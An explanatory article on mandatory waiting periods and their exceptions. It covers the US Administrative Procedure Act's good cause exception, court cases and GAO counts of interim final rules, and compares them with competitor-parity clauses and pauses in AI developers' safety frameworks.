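# Emergency and competitor-parity exceptions to mandatory waiting periods

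## Waiting requirements and the exceptions to them

A waiting requirement is a rule that prevents an act or policy change from taking effect until a set time has passed or a set condition is met. Legislatures impose such rules on government agencies, and some AI developers have imposed them on themselves. These rules nearly always include exceptions, which allow the wait to be skipped in stated circumstances while the rule stays in force. Urgency exceptions are based on the harm that waiting would cause, and competitor-parity exceptions on what a rival has done.

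The COVID-19 pandemic produced many urgency exceptions in the United States. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes a rule that the Department of Health and Human Services issued in April 2020. The rule temporarily loosened requirements in Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs for older and poorer Americans. A federal agency must ordinarily publish a proposed rule and take public comments before making it final, a procedure called notice and comment. The department skipped this procedure, arguing that following it during a public health emergency would be "contrary to the public interest". That phrase comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how agencies make rules, which calls this kind of justification "good cause".

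OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most dangerous capabilities of its models, contains a competitor-parity clause. OpenAI promises not to release models with such capabilities until it has built sufficient safeguards. But it may lower its requirements, subject to conditions, if it can confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, lists the clause under "shifts in the frontier landscape".

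### What a wait is for

The oldest reason for a waiting period is to give outsiders time to object. People who will live under a rule often know things its drafters do not, and they cannot pass them on if they first hear of the rule on the day it takes effect. According to GAO, courts and others have credited public participation with improving rules, treating affected people more fairly, and making agencies politically accountable. A delay also gives tempers time to cool, since a measure that seemed unavoidable in the week of a disaster or a rival's product launch may seem less so a month later. It also leaves time to find errors that surface only when someone tries to work out how to comply.

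A wait after the decision serves a different purpose, since another 30 days will not improve a rule whose text the agency has already settled. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* quotes a passage in which courts have explained that this later delay exists to give people "a reasonable time to adjust their behavior".

All of these waits delay a change to a rule. They last for a set time or until a fixed series of steps is complete, and everyone can see when they are over. Other waits delay an act until a condition is met, such as OpenAI's promise not to release a dangerous model until the safeguards are sufficient. This kind of wait has no set end date and ends when someone judges that the condition has been met. In AI, the developer who has been waiting usually makes that judgment.

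AI developers have imposed such waits. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it ran smaller ones to test its safeguards. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the company's highest danger level for cyberattack, and it had recently dealt with a security incident involving another company, Hugging Face. It wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that in November Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, paused the general release of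 new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

These pauses are good evidence that developers will sometimes stop. They are weaker evidence that a written rule made them stop, since OpenAI described its slowdown as a decision to take the time its standards needed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, allowed for both voluntary and required pauses in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the November pause. He wrote that much depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong (Amodei, 2026).

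### The ordinary path of a US rule

An ordinary federal rule goes through four steps.

1. The agency publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice sets out the legal authority for the rule, its terms or the issues it raises, and how the public can take part.
2. Members of the public send in comments, often through the website regulations.gov. The agency may hold public meetings as well.
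3. The agency considers the comments and publishes a final rule, with a concise statement of its basis and purpose.
4. The rule takes effect, generally no sooner than 30 days after publication.

The Congressional Review Act lengthens the last step for major rules, which are roughly those with large economic effects. The agency must send a major rule to Congress, and the rule can't take effect until 60 days after Congress receives it or the Federal Register prints it, whichever comes later. Congress can use that time to reject the rule by a joint resolution. Only 1,177 of the more than 27,000 rules that agencies published between January 2013 and January 2025 were major, by GAO's count.

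An interim final rule leaves this path before the first step. The agency writes the rule and publishes it as final, usually with no earlier proposal, and the rule can bind people at once. Comments come afterwards. The agency typically announces that it will answer the significant ones and issue a further final rule with any changes they call for. An agency that relies on good cause for this must state its finding in the published rule and briefly explain it. (A direct final rule is something else. Agencies use it for routine matters that they expect nobody to oppose, and they must withdraw it if adverse comments arrive.)

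An agency that skips the comment period is not automatically excused from the 30-day or 60-day delay before a rule takes effect. It can claim good cause to waive either delay too, but some courts treat the 30-day delay as a separate question with an easier test, according to the Congressional Research Service. The case law on what counts as good cause is long and untidy.

A July 2021 rule on surprise medical bills shows how the two waits can conflict. Congress had passed protections for patients that would apply to health plans from January 2022. The four agencies in charge acknowledged that they might have finished the full procedure by then, but insurers and others would have had too little time left to prepare, so the agencies issued an interim final rule. They also argued that patients might put off care for fear of the bills. In effect, the agencies gave up the public's time to object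 beforehand to protect the industry's time to adjust.

### What an AI safety framework is, and who can change it

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which safeguards each dangerous capability requires before the developer trains or releases a model. These safeguards include securing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft and protecting against misuse by customers.

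OpenAI's version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area the company sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology, for instance, if it gives a person with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have strong protections against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. At Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified adequate ones.

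Frameworks began as voluntary documents, and Anthropic still describes its own as voluntary, but California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now call for them. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both. It presented the document as an addition to its Preparedness Framework, which it said in May 2026 "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, drew on the same two sets of rules for a template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025).

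Most of the people who can change a framework are people it restrains. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group appointed by the company's leadership reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, though a board committee can review the decision and the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its Governance Framework within 30 days of making them, whereas a US agency normally has to publish a rule at least 30 days before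 it takes effect.

Most AI developers do not commit to a notice period before changing a framework. Competitor-parity clauses therefore mostly allow developers to skip or shorten the second kind of wait, the hold on training or release until safeguards are sufficient.

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, including five times in 2026, so a reader who wants to know what the company has promised has to check the policy's date. Not every revision loosened the policy. In April 2026, for example, the company gave its trust the power to demand an outside review of its risk assessments.

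### Exception, amendment, waiver and breach

A rule can fail to constrain behavior for several reasons, and people tend not to distinguish them. Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model above the High threshold in biology until its misuse safeguards are sufficient. It now has such a model, but the safeguards are half built, and a rival has just released a comparable model with no safeguards.

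If the framework contains a competitor-parity clause, the developer can invoke this exception to release with weaker safeguards. It must meet any conditions the clause attaches and claim that the stated circumstances exist. The promise still applies to other areas of danger, and critics can ask whether the rival's model was comparable.

The developer could instead amend the framework so that High capability in biology no longer requires those safeguards. The amendment would also change the rule for every later model, and it need not mention the rival.

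A waiver comes from somebody else. If a regulator had the power to enforce the promise, and gave the developer permission to release this one model early, the developer would have a waiver. Voluntary frameworks have no obvious counterpart, because no outside body owns the rule. US rulemaking does. In the CARES Act of 2020 Congress directed the Small Business Administration to write the rules for its emergency payroll loans without regard to notice and comment. The agency did not have to prove an emergency to anybody, since the body that made the requirement had lifted it. (It claimed good cause for many of those rules anyway.)

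A developer could also breach the rule by releasing the model early, without changing the rule or invoking an exception. OpenAI provides for this by letting employees report suspected violations and committing to investigate them and correct those it substantiates.

The line between exception and amendment matters most for AI, because a developer can often get the same result with either. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company amended this commitment by replacing the policy. It now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally. Its reason was the conduct of competitors, which is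 also the reason for a competitor-parity clause. But Anthropic could make the change without invoking a clause or waiting for a rival to take any particular action, and it acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

Federal agencies have much less room to change their own waiting requirements. An agency cannot rewrite the Administrative Procedure Act, and it must ordinarily go through notice and comment again to repeal one of its own rules. An agency in a hurry therefore has to rely mainly on the exception, so the conditions on the exception limit what it can do. The conditions on a developer's competitor-parity clause can bind the developer only as firmly as the procedure for amending the framework that contains the clause.

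### The basic trade-off

Exceptions exist because waiting can be more dangerous than acting immediately. The Congressional Research Service describes two cases in which agencies skipped notice and comment. In the first, the Federal Aviation Administration imposed special operating procedures on air-tour operators after seven helicopter accidents in a year, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision. If the agency had spent months collecting comments, passengers would have kept flying under rules it thought unsafe. In the second, the Environmental Protection Agency issued an interim final rule in 2012 that let makers of heavy-duty diesel engines sell engines that violated its standards if they paid a penalty. A court found that the rule addressed no threat to the public, only the difficulties one manufacturer had brought on itself. The rule had denied everyone with a stake in the engine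 standards the chance to comment first, without protecting the public.

Let *p* be the probability that the emergency is real, *W* the harm from waiting if it is, and *S* the harm from skipping the wait if it is not. Skipping is the better choice when *pW* is greater than (1 − *p*)*S*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *S*/(*W* + *S*). If waiting in a real emergency would do ten times as much harm as skipping in a false one, the agency should skip whenever it thinks the emergency is more than about 9 percent likely to be real. This calculation is too simple, since a hasty rule can be a bad one even in a real emergency, but it shows why a waiting requirement should have exceptions. The problem with exceptions is that the party estimating *p* is usually the one that wants to skip the wait.

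These quantities are harder to estimate for AI developers. In a real emergency, a rival's release has already raised the danger to the world, so a careful developer that holds back loses its position and protects hardly anyone. In a false emergency, the rival's system turns out to be weaker or better guarded than it looked, and the developer that skips the wait adds a new danger. An agency can revise an interim rule after receiving comments, but a developer may be unable to correct its mistake, because OpenAI tracks only capabilities whose harms would be immediate or beyond remedy. If skipping the wait in a false emergency does ten times as much harm as waiting in a real one, the probability of a real emergency needed to justify skipping it rises from 9 percent to about 91 percent.

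## What counts as good cause for skipping public comment

The Administrative Procedure Act allows an agency to skip notice and comment when it "for good cause finds" that the procedure is "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" (U.S. Code, 2014). The agency cannot use this exception where another statute requires notice or a hearing. Most of the clause's meaning comes from judges' interpretations.

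Before passing the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946, Congress considered and rejected a narrower version that would have excused agencies from public comment only for "unavoidable lack of time or other emergency", according to the Congressional Research Service. The clause it adopted also lets agencies skip comment on rules too minor for the public to care about. But the House committee wrote that this was not an "escape clause" for agencies to use at will, and that courts should check their reasons.

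A separate clause, section 553(d)(3), lets an agency waive the 30-day delay. It requires only "good cause found and published with the rule" and lists no grounds. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency rules, compared the two waivers in *American Federation of Government Emp., AFL CIO v. Block* (1981). Courts that treat the 30-day test as easier to meet ask the agency to weigh the need for immediate effect against fairness to people who must prepare for the rule.

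An agency can have good cause to skip the 30-day waiting period but not public comment, as the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, found in a 1992 case about navel oranges. The Secretary of Agriculture set weekly limits on how many oranges could go to market, on the advice of a committee that revised its projections right up to the week in question. The court accepted that nobody could set a sensible limit 30 days ahead, but it did not accept the lack of public comment. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee met regularly and in public, so the Secretary could have announced the meetings and taken comments every week.

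The Congressional Review Act lets agencies waive the 60-day delay for major rules on the same three grounds as the comment clause, repeated word for word. An agency that claims one of them can choose the date its rule takes effect. But the Act also provides that no "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it is open to judicial review (U.S. Code, sections 805 and 808). On that wording, a court can reject an agency's reasons for skipping comment but cannot review the same reasons when the agency uses them to skip the 60 days.

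An agency with good cause to skip public comment is also exempt from the Regulatory Flexibility Act, which makes agencies study how their rules affect small businesses, and from parts of the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act. These requirements apply only when an agency has to publish a proposed rule.

### The three grounds

Courts still rely on definitions from a manual that the Attorney General issued in 1947. According to the manual, comment is *impracticable* when it would keep an agency from carrying out its functions on time. In *Utility Solid Waste Activities Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2001), the D.C. Circuit gave the example of a safety investigation that shows a new rule must be in place immediately. In 2004, the same court allowed the Federal Aviation Administration to skip comment on a rule for revoking pilots' certificates on security grounds, because the agency feared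 more attacks like those of September 11.

Claims about workload and deadlines are harder. In *Petry v. Block* (1984), the D.C. Circuit accepted one from an Agriculture Department office that had three full-time employees and a short deadline from Congress to write several rules. The court stressed that neither the deadline nor the short staffing would have been enough alone. An agency that cites only its own convenience or budget is likely to lose. A federal trial court wrote in 2017 that concern for an agency's "own bottom line" hardly amounts to the kind of emergency the exception requires.

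Comment is *unnecessary* when a rule is routine and makes no real difference to the industry or the public, or when the agency has no choice about what to do. In 1982 the D.C. Circuit accepted the second reason, calling comment on a non-discretionary action a "futile gesture".

*Utility Solid Waste* shows that even a small change can fail this test. A 1998 rule let people keep using concrete and other porous surfaces after spills of PCBs, toxic chemicals once common in electrical equipment, if they cleaned, painted and marked the surfaces. These conditions applied only if the contamination left on the surface exceeded a set level. A year later the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) deleted that threshold without taking comments, explaining that it was correcting a find-and-replace error made in WordPerfect. The conditions now depended on the concentration of the spilled liquid, however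 little remained on the surface.

The D.C. Circuit believed the explanation but still struck down the change, because it brought many more surfaces under the rule and increased the burden on their owners, who were "greatly interested" in it. The EPA also argued that agencies, like courts, have an inherent power to fix technical errors. The judges answered that Congress corrects its own drafting errors by passing another law, and an agency that writes binding rules must likewise use the procedures Congress gave it. Whether comment is unnecessary therefore depends on how the change affects people, even if the agency had an innocent reason for making it.

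In the manual, *contrary to the public interest* is quite narrow, although it sounds like the broadest of the three grounds. It covers cases in which advance notice would defeat the purpose of the rule. Price controls are the standard example. During the 1970s oil crisis, the Federal Energy Administration changed its price rules without warning. A specialist appeals court agreed that producers who knew of a coming price increase might hold back oil until it arrived, and that notice of a freeze could set off a "massive rush to raise prices".

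Other agencies have tried the same reasoning with less success. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission argued in 1992 that notice of stricter rules on pipeline construction would make companies hurry to build before the rules took effect. The D.C. Circuit replied that prices can change overnight, but companies plan construction long in advance, and the commission had offered no evidence that they could speed it up. The Ninth Circuit twice rejected a claim that notice of new asylum procedures would cause a surge of border crossings. It reasoned that notice of almost any restriction will prompt some people to act before it takes effect. If that were enough for good cause, agencies could skip comment on most restrictions.

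GAO reported in 2012 that agencies tended to use "impracticable" for deadlines, "contrary to the public interest" for emergencies and threats to safety, and "unnecessary" for technical corrections or rules whose content a statute had already set. Agencies often cite more than one ground for the same rule, and courts rarely distinguish "impracticable" from "contrary to the public interest" in an emergency.

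### How closely courts look at a claim

In nearly all these cases, judges repeat that the exception is to be "narrowly construed and only reluctantly countenanced". In the diesel engine case, the court applied that standard to an agency that offered several plausible reasons at once.

In 2001 the EPA announced that heavy-duty diesel engines would have to emit 95 percent less nitrogen oxide by 2010. Most manufacturers spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a technology that worked. Navistar chose a different one, which did not meet the standard, and kept selling its engines by using saved emission credits. In October 2011 it told the EPA that the credits would run out sometime in 2012. The agency estimated that Navistar might have only three or four months left. In January 2012 the EPA issued an interim final rule that let manufacturers sell noncompliant engines for a penalty of $1,919 each,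 as long as the engines emitted no more than two and a half times the permitted amount. Mack Trucks and Volvo, which had met the standard, sued.

In *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012), the D.C. Circuit rejected the EPA's reasons for skipping public comment. The agency mainly worried that Navistar might be unable to sell a full line of engines. The court replied that any manufacturer whose product fails a standard could point to similar harm to its workers and customers. The EPA also relied on *American Federation of Government Employees v. Block*, but that case involved a danger to the whole poultry industry and its customers, and an unexpected court decision had forced the agency in that case to act.

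The EPA also pointed out that the rule was temporary. The court answered that if this were enough, agencies could issue interim rules for any plausible reason and the exception "would soon swallow the notice and comment rule". The agency also claimed that it had merely put numbers into an existing formula, but the judges replied that the decision to offer penalties at all was neither routine nor minor.

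The EPA's last reason was that letting manufacturers pay penalties early posed "no risk to the public interest". According to the D.C. Circuit, this turned the statute upside down. The agency had to show that holding a comment period would harm the public, and it had shown only that skipping one would not. The difference is important for anyone drafting an exception, because a harmlessness test would excuse the agency from most waits. (The emergency was also less pressing than it had looked. Seven months after its warning, Navistar still had credits and was using them.)

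Courts also expect the agency's record to document the threat. The leading example is *Sorenson Communications Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2014), a D.C. Circuit case about a fund that pays for captioned telephone calls for people with hearing loss. Sorenson was giving its phones away with the captions switched on, and payments from the fund were far above projections. In January 2013 the commission issued interim rules without taking comments. The rules required new users who got a phone free or for less than $75 to have a professional certify their hearing loss, and required every phone to come with captions switched off. The commission explained that without action "there could be insufficient funds available".

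The only figures came from a commissioner who dissented in part. The commission had collected $128 million for the year, and the fund had paid out $70 million in the first six months. It faced obligations of between $108 million and $159 million for the rest of the year, so on those figures it was at least $50 million short. The court called this cause for concern, perhaps, "but hardly a crisis". It asked when the money would run out, whether that would happen before a comment period could end, and whether the commission could have raised contributions or borrowed in the meantime. The commission had not answered these basic questions, and without the answers nobody could tell whether it had time to hear from the public, so the ruling is less severe than the shortfall makes it look.

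The idea of a price threshold seems to have come from one of Sorenson's competitors, Hamilton Relay, in a letter dated 15 days before the interim rules came out. The commission relied heavily on the letter, although it contained no evidence that a threshold was needed or would work. An agency that skips public comment may therefore still hear from parties with an interest in the outcome.

The last common test is whether the agency caused the urgency by delaying. Several courts have held that waits of six to eight months undercut an agency's claim that it had no time for comment. In 1989 the Ninth Circuit rejected an emergency claim from the Federal Aviation Administration, which had taken two years to issue the rules. Without this test, an agency could create an emergency by waiting until a deadline was close.

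The Supreme Court considered a dispute over delay in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022). On November 5, 2021, the Secretary of Health and Human Services issued an interim final rule requiring health care facilities that take Medicare or Medicaid money to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19, with medical and religious exemptions. In some facilities, at least 35 percent of the staff were unvaccinated. The Secretary found that unvaccinated staff could infect patients and that fear of infection was keeping other patients from seeking care. The Secretary considered further delay dangerous because the Delta variant was spreading and winter was coming.

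The Court voted five to four to let the rule take effect while the litigation continued. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report Biden v. Missouri 21A240*, the Court accepted the approaching winter as good cause and held that a two-month delay was not inconsistent with good cause. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the dissenters, noted that vaccines had been widely available for ten months and that President Biden had announced the mandate two months before the rule appeared. He saw no principle that would stop other agencies from choosing to "regulate first and listen later".

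Much of the disagreement is about the date from which to measure the delay. Two months had passed since the announcement, which looks like ordinary drafting time for a complicated rule, but ten months had passed since vaccines became available, which looks like time in which the department could have held a comment period. The best argument for the shorter count is that the facts had changed, since an emergency claim that would have been wrong in the spring may be right in the fall. But any agency whose problem grows worse while it waits can make this argument. A delay test therefore works best when the agency has to state the date it first knew enough to act.

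Lower courts rejected good cause claims for some other COVID-19 rules because they asked why each particular rule could not wait, and did not accept the pandemic as a general reason to skip public comment.

### Other ways around public comment

Agencies can skip comment on many rules without claiming good cause. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules about military and foreign affairs, agency management and personnel, and public property, loans, grants, benefits and contracts. It also exempts an agency's internal procedures, general statements of policy and interpretations of existing law, none of which bind the public as a regulation does. An agency that uses one of these exemptions must show that its rule fits the category, whether or not the rule is urgent.

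Because the exemptions are separate, a rule may survive on one if a court rejects another, so a cautious agency often claims several. A June 2025 rule on civil penalties for immigration violations, for example, invoked good cause, the foreign affairs exemption and the exemption for agency procedure.

Direct final rules are closer to good cause, since they rest on the idea that comment is unnecessary. But the agency has to test that idea by inviting objections before the rule takes effect. If the EPA had used this procedure for its find-and-replace correction, the companies that later sued could have stopped it by sending a letter of objection. GAO reviewed 12 major direct final rules for 2013 to 2025. The Department of Energy issued 11 of them, under a statute that sets up a version of the procedure for energy and water conservation standards. The agencies reported no adverse comments on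 any of the 12.

Congress can also require an agency to act quickly, as it did for the pandemic payroll loans. A tight statutory deadline does not by itself excuse an agency from taking comments, and the Administrative Procedure Act provides that a later statute overrides its procedures only if it does so expressly. But courts have read some statutes as overriding those procedures without mentioning the Act, where Congress set out a different procedure that an agency could not combine with notice and comment. Courts have sometimes disagreed about the same statute, and that uncertainty gives an agency a reason to claim good cause as well, as the Small Business Administration did for many of its loan rules.

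### Using good cause to repeal rules

Most of the cases so far concern agencies that wanted to impose a rule quickly. Repealing a rule ordinarily requires notice and comment too, and whether an agency can use good cause to skip them is a harder question. Some new administrations, frustrated by this requirement, have tried to use good cause to delay or undo their predecessors' rules. The Department of Energy lost such a case in 2004 after postponing a rule without taking comments.

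The second Trump administration made the practice a general instruction. On February 19, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14219, which gave agencies 60 days to identify unlawful and potentially unlawful regulations and directed them to plan for repeal. *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, a presidential memorandum issued on April 9, listed ten Supreme Court decisions against which agencies should check their rules. It directed them to repeal "facially unlawful" rules without notice and comment where doing so was consistent with the good cause exception. Each repeal needed only a brief statement of why the exception applied. An agency that had identified a rule as possibly unlawful but decided to keep it had to explain why to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations.

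That office added its own guidance on October 21, 2025, in memorandum M-25-36. Its stated aim was to "bolster, streamline, and speed" the removal of unlawful rules and other deregulation, as quoted in DLA Piper's *Accelerating deregulation* (2025). The office gave itself 14 days to review the repeal of a facially unlawful rule and 28 days for most other deregulatory actions, according to IHMM, which certifies hazardous materials professionals. It also told agencies to rely on good cause and interim final rules. It reasoned that agencies need no detailed record or public comment when the case for repeal is "purely legal", according to a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives*.

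The Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the office also pointed agencies to section 553(d)(1), which lets a rule that relieves a restriction take effect without the 30-day delay. That provision gives agencies a much stronger legal basis, because Congress wrote it for such rules, but it does not excuse them from taking comments first.

The President's argument that comment is unnecessary runs like this:

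1. A Supreme Court decision shows that an existing rule is unlawful.
2. The law therefore requires the agency to repeal the rule.
3. Comments cannot change what the law requires.
4. So comment is "unnecessary", and the agency has good cause to skip it.

The first two premises have problems, but the third is sound. If an agency truly has no choice, a comment period is the "futile gesture" the D.C. Circuit described in 1982, and it keeps people under an unlawful rule for months longer.

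Unless a court has already ruled on a regulation, somebody has to decide whether a decision about a different rule makes this one unlawful too, and lawyers often disagree about that. In a similar case in 1982, where an agency had declared its own regulations defective, the D.C. Circuit held that whether they were defective was itself "worthy of notice and an opportunity to comment". The problem is worse under M-25-36, because agencies are to treat a rule as unlawful if it does not rest on the "single, best meaning" of the statute. That phrase comes from *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the first decision on the President's list. But the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* that judges must use their independent judgment about what a statute means, so an agency's view that its old reading was wrong gets no more deference than the old reading did.

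The second premise depends on repeal being the only remedy. Often an agency could instead narrow the rule, replace it, or remove one section, and people affected by the rule will have views about which is best. The D.C. Circuit recognized this in *Friends of Animals v. Bernhardt* (2020), the nearest thing to a precedent in the administration's favor. The Department of the Interior had withdrawn some rules without taking comments after the court found that it had issued them by an improper procedure, and the court allowed the withdrawal. But the court cautioned that an agency must take comments before abandoning a whole rule if a court has held only part of it illegal. It also suggested that an agency could not skip comment if a court had merely sent a rule back for a better explanation.

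The President's second argument was that keeping and enforcing an unlawful regulation is "clearly contrary to the public interest". Even if that is true, under *Mack Trucks* the statute requires the agency to show that the comment period would harm the public, not just that the rule does. A defender could reply that every month of comment prolongs the harm, which has some force when an unlawful rule is doing serious damage. But any agency that wants to repeal a rule thinks the rule is harmful, so if this were sufficient, repeals would hardly ever need comment. The argument is also hard to square with the delay test. One of the ten decisions on the President's list, *Michigan v. EPA*, dates from 2015, and an agency that has waited ten years since a ruling will find it hard to explain why it cannot wait two more months for comments.

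The President told agencies to skip comment only where the exception allows it, and it will allow some repeals under the directives. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New OMB Memorandum Signals Push to Accelerate Deregulatory Actions* (2025) observes that the directives cannot change the exception itself. Rules repealed without comment could be more vulnerable in court.

Agencies have also claimed good cause when they do not call a rule unlawful. The Congressional Research Service found that by August 2025 they had done so to extend compliance deadlines for rules they were reconsidering, including emission standards for the oil and gas industry and for steel plants. In April 2025 the Department of Energy repealed its definition of a showerhead, citing a specific order from the President. These claims are harder to fit under the statute. Even if a presidential order leaves an agency's officials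 no choice, the public may still have something to say about the rule.

The administration has also used the exception to tighten rules. In September 2025 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration issued an interim final rule, effective immediately, that sharply restricted which foreign drivers could get a "non-domiciled" commercial driving license. States issue these licenses to people whose permanent home is in another country. Drivers and unions challenged the rule, and in November the D.C. Circuit put it on hold while it considered the case. Judges grant such a stay when they think the challengers will probably win, so it is weaker evidence of what counts as good cause than a full decision like *Mack Trucks*.

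## How often agencies skip prior comment, and what follows

Court cases are a poor guide to how often agencies use good cause, because a rule reaches a judge only if someone has the money and motive to sue, as Mack Trucks and Volvo did. Most rules that skip prior comment presumably never reach court. The best evidence about them comes from GAO, which counted them in studies published in 1998, 2012 and August 2026.

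### The 2026 count

For the latest study, GAO looked for every major rule that an executive branch agency published as an interim final or direct final rule, without proposing it first, between January 20, 2013 and January 20, 2025. (A rule is usually major if it affects the economy by $100 million or more a year.) A search of government databases produced 134 candidates. Six had been proposed first, which left 116 interim final rules and 12 direct final rules. Two analysts separately read the documents for each rule and recorded whether the agency cited good cause, whether the rule responded to the pandemic, and whether it included information about costs and benefits. A third analyst settled disagreements.

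The analysts recorded what the agencies wrote without judging whether any claim of good cause was justified, so the study can show how often agencies used the exception but not how often they abused it.

The 128 rules made up 11 percent of the 1,177 major rules published in those twelve years. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of the 116 interim rules, or 71 percent. They called comment "contrary to the public interest" in 75 of these, "impracticable" in 53 and "unnecessary" in 13. The figures overlap because agencies cited at least two grounds for 52 of the rules. "Unnecessary" probably comes last because an agency can hardly argue that the public has no interest in a rule worth $100 million a year. It can still argue that it had no choice about the content, as the Drug Enforcement Administration did in 2020 when it copied the terms of a new opioid treatment law into its regulations.

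Nearly all of the other 34 interim rules relied on a different exemption in the Administrative Procedure Act or on another statute. For five, GAO found no distinct reason. This probably matters little because, judging by their titles, all five concerned grants, loans or similar programs. The Act exempts such programs, and an agency that uses that exemption does not have to say so.

### The pandemic surge

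Agencies issued between three and ten of these rules a year from 2013 to 2019, then 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021. The rules that GAO lists break down by year and type as follows.

| Year | Interim final rules | Of these, responses to COVID-19 | Direct final rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 (from January 20) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2014 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2015 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2017 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
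| 2018 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2019 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | 45 | 38 | 0 |
| 2021 | 24 | 16 | 0 |
| 2022 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2024 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| 2025 (to January 20) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The surge consisted almost entirely of rules about the pandemic. Agencies issued seven unrelated rules in 2020 and eight in 2021, which is within the range of the earlier years. If officials had used the emergency as cover to push through other business without comment, those numbers should have risen too. (An agency could have passed off unrelated business as a pandemic measure, and a count based on the agencies' own descriptions would not catch that.)

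The Small Business Administration issued 30 of the 55 pandemic rules for the Paycheck Protection Program, an emergency payroll loan program for which Congress had told it to skip notice and comment. It relied on that instruction alone for 14 of the rules and also claimed good cause for the other 16. The remaining 25 pandemic rules all cited good cause. Agencies therefore cited good cause for 41 pandemic rules but needed it for at most 25.

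After 2021 the numbers fell below their old level. Agencies issued eight major interim rules from 2022 to 2024, compared with ten in 2013 alone. The total for 2023 and 2024 looks more like a return to normal because nine of the 15 rules were direct final rules, which have little to do with emergencies. Eight of those nine set energy standards for products such as clothes dryers and dishwashers.

Agencies also did less economic analysis during the pandemic. An executive order requires them to assess the costs and benefits of important rules, but in an emergency they need only do so as far as practicable. Before the public health emergency, 38 of 41 rules (93 percent) included information on economic effects. During the pandemic 18 of 55 did, and afterwards 14 of 15. The payroll loan rules also account for much of this drop, since none of those 30 rules included the information. Without them,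 the pandemic figure is 18 of 25, or 72 percent, still well below the level before the emergency. GAO checked only whether the information was included, not whether the analysis was good.

### What happens to an interim rule afterwards

When an agency issues an interim rule, it promises to consider public comments afterward. The first step is to invite them, which agencies did for 115 of the 116 interim rules. They received comments on 109, ranging from one comment to more than 120,000.

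Agencies were much less reliable about the second part. They reissued 52 of the interim rules as final rules, and in 49 of those they explained how they had considered the comments. The other 64 interim rules, or 55 percent of the total, had no later final rule. No general law requires an agency to finalize an interim rule, which can remain binding for as long as the agency takes no further action.

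Some of the 64 have innocent explanations. In June 2020 the Small Business Administration published revisions to its first interim rule on payroll loans, more revisions two days later, and more again on June 26. Rules for a short emergency program that change that often may never need a final version. The Department of Veterans Affairs issued one interim rule on medication copayments for 2014 and another for 2015, and there is little left to finalize in such a rule once the year is over.

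GAO did not identify the 64 rules, but its other figures limit how many of them these explanations can cover. At least 34 were not payroll loan rules, since there were only 30 of those. Only ten of the 116 rules date from 2022 or later, so at least 54 of the 64 had gone more than three years without a final version. In its 2012 study, GAO found that agencies that did finalize their interim rules took 452 days on average, although the slowest took more than six years.

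The 2012 study also gives some idea of what the public loses. GAO examined 123 major rules that agencies had issued without a proposal between 2003 and 2010. Agencies had invited comments on 77 of them. By June 2012 they had followed up on 51 and changed the text of 31, most often because of the comments. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, dropped two provisions from a 2009 rule on screening air cargo, which made the rule cheaper to comply with.

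In the other 26 cases, the agency published neither a follow-up rule nor a response. One of these rules defined "pre-existing condition" for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, and drew 4,627 comments. Officials told GAO that about 4,100 of these concerned a single aspect of the rule and that the comments had informed later guidance, but commenters could not have learned this from the Federal Register.

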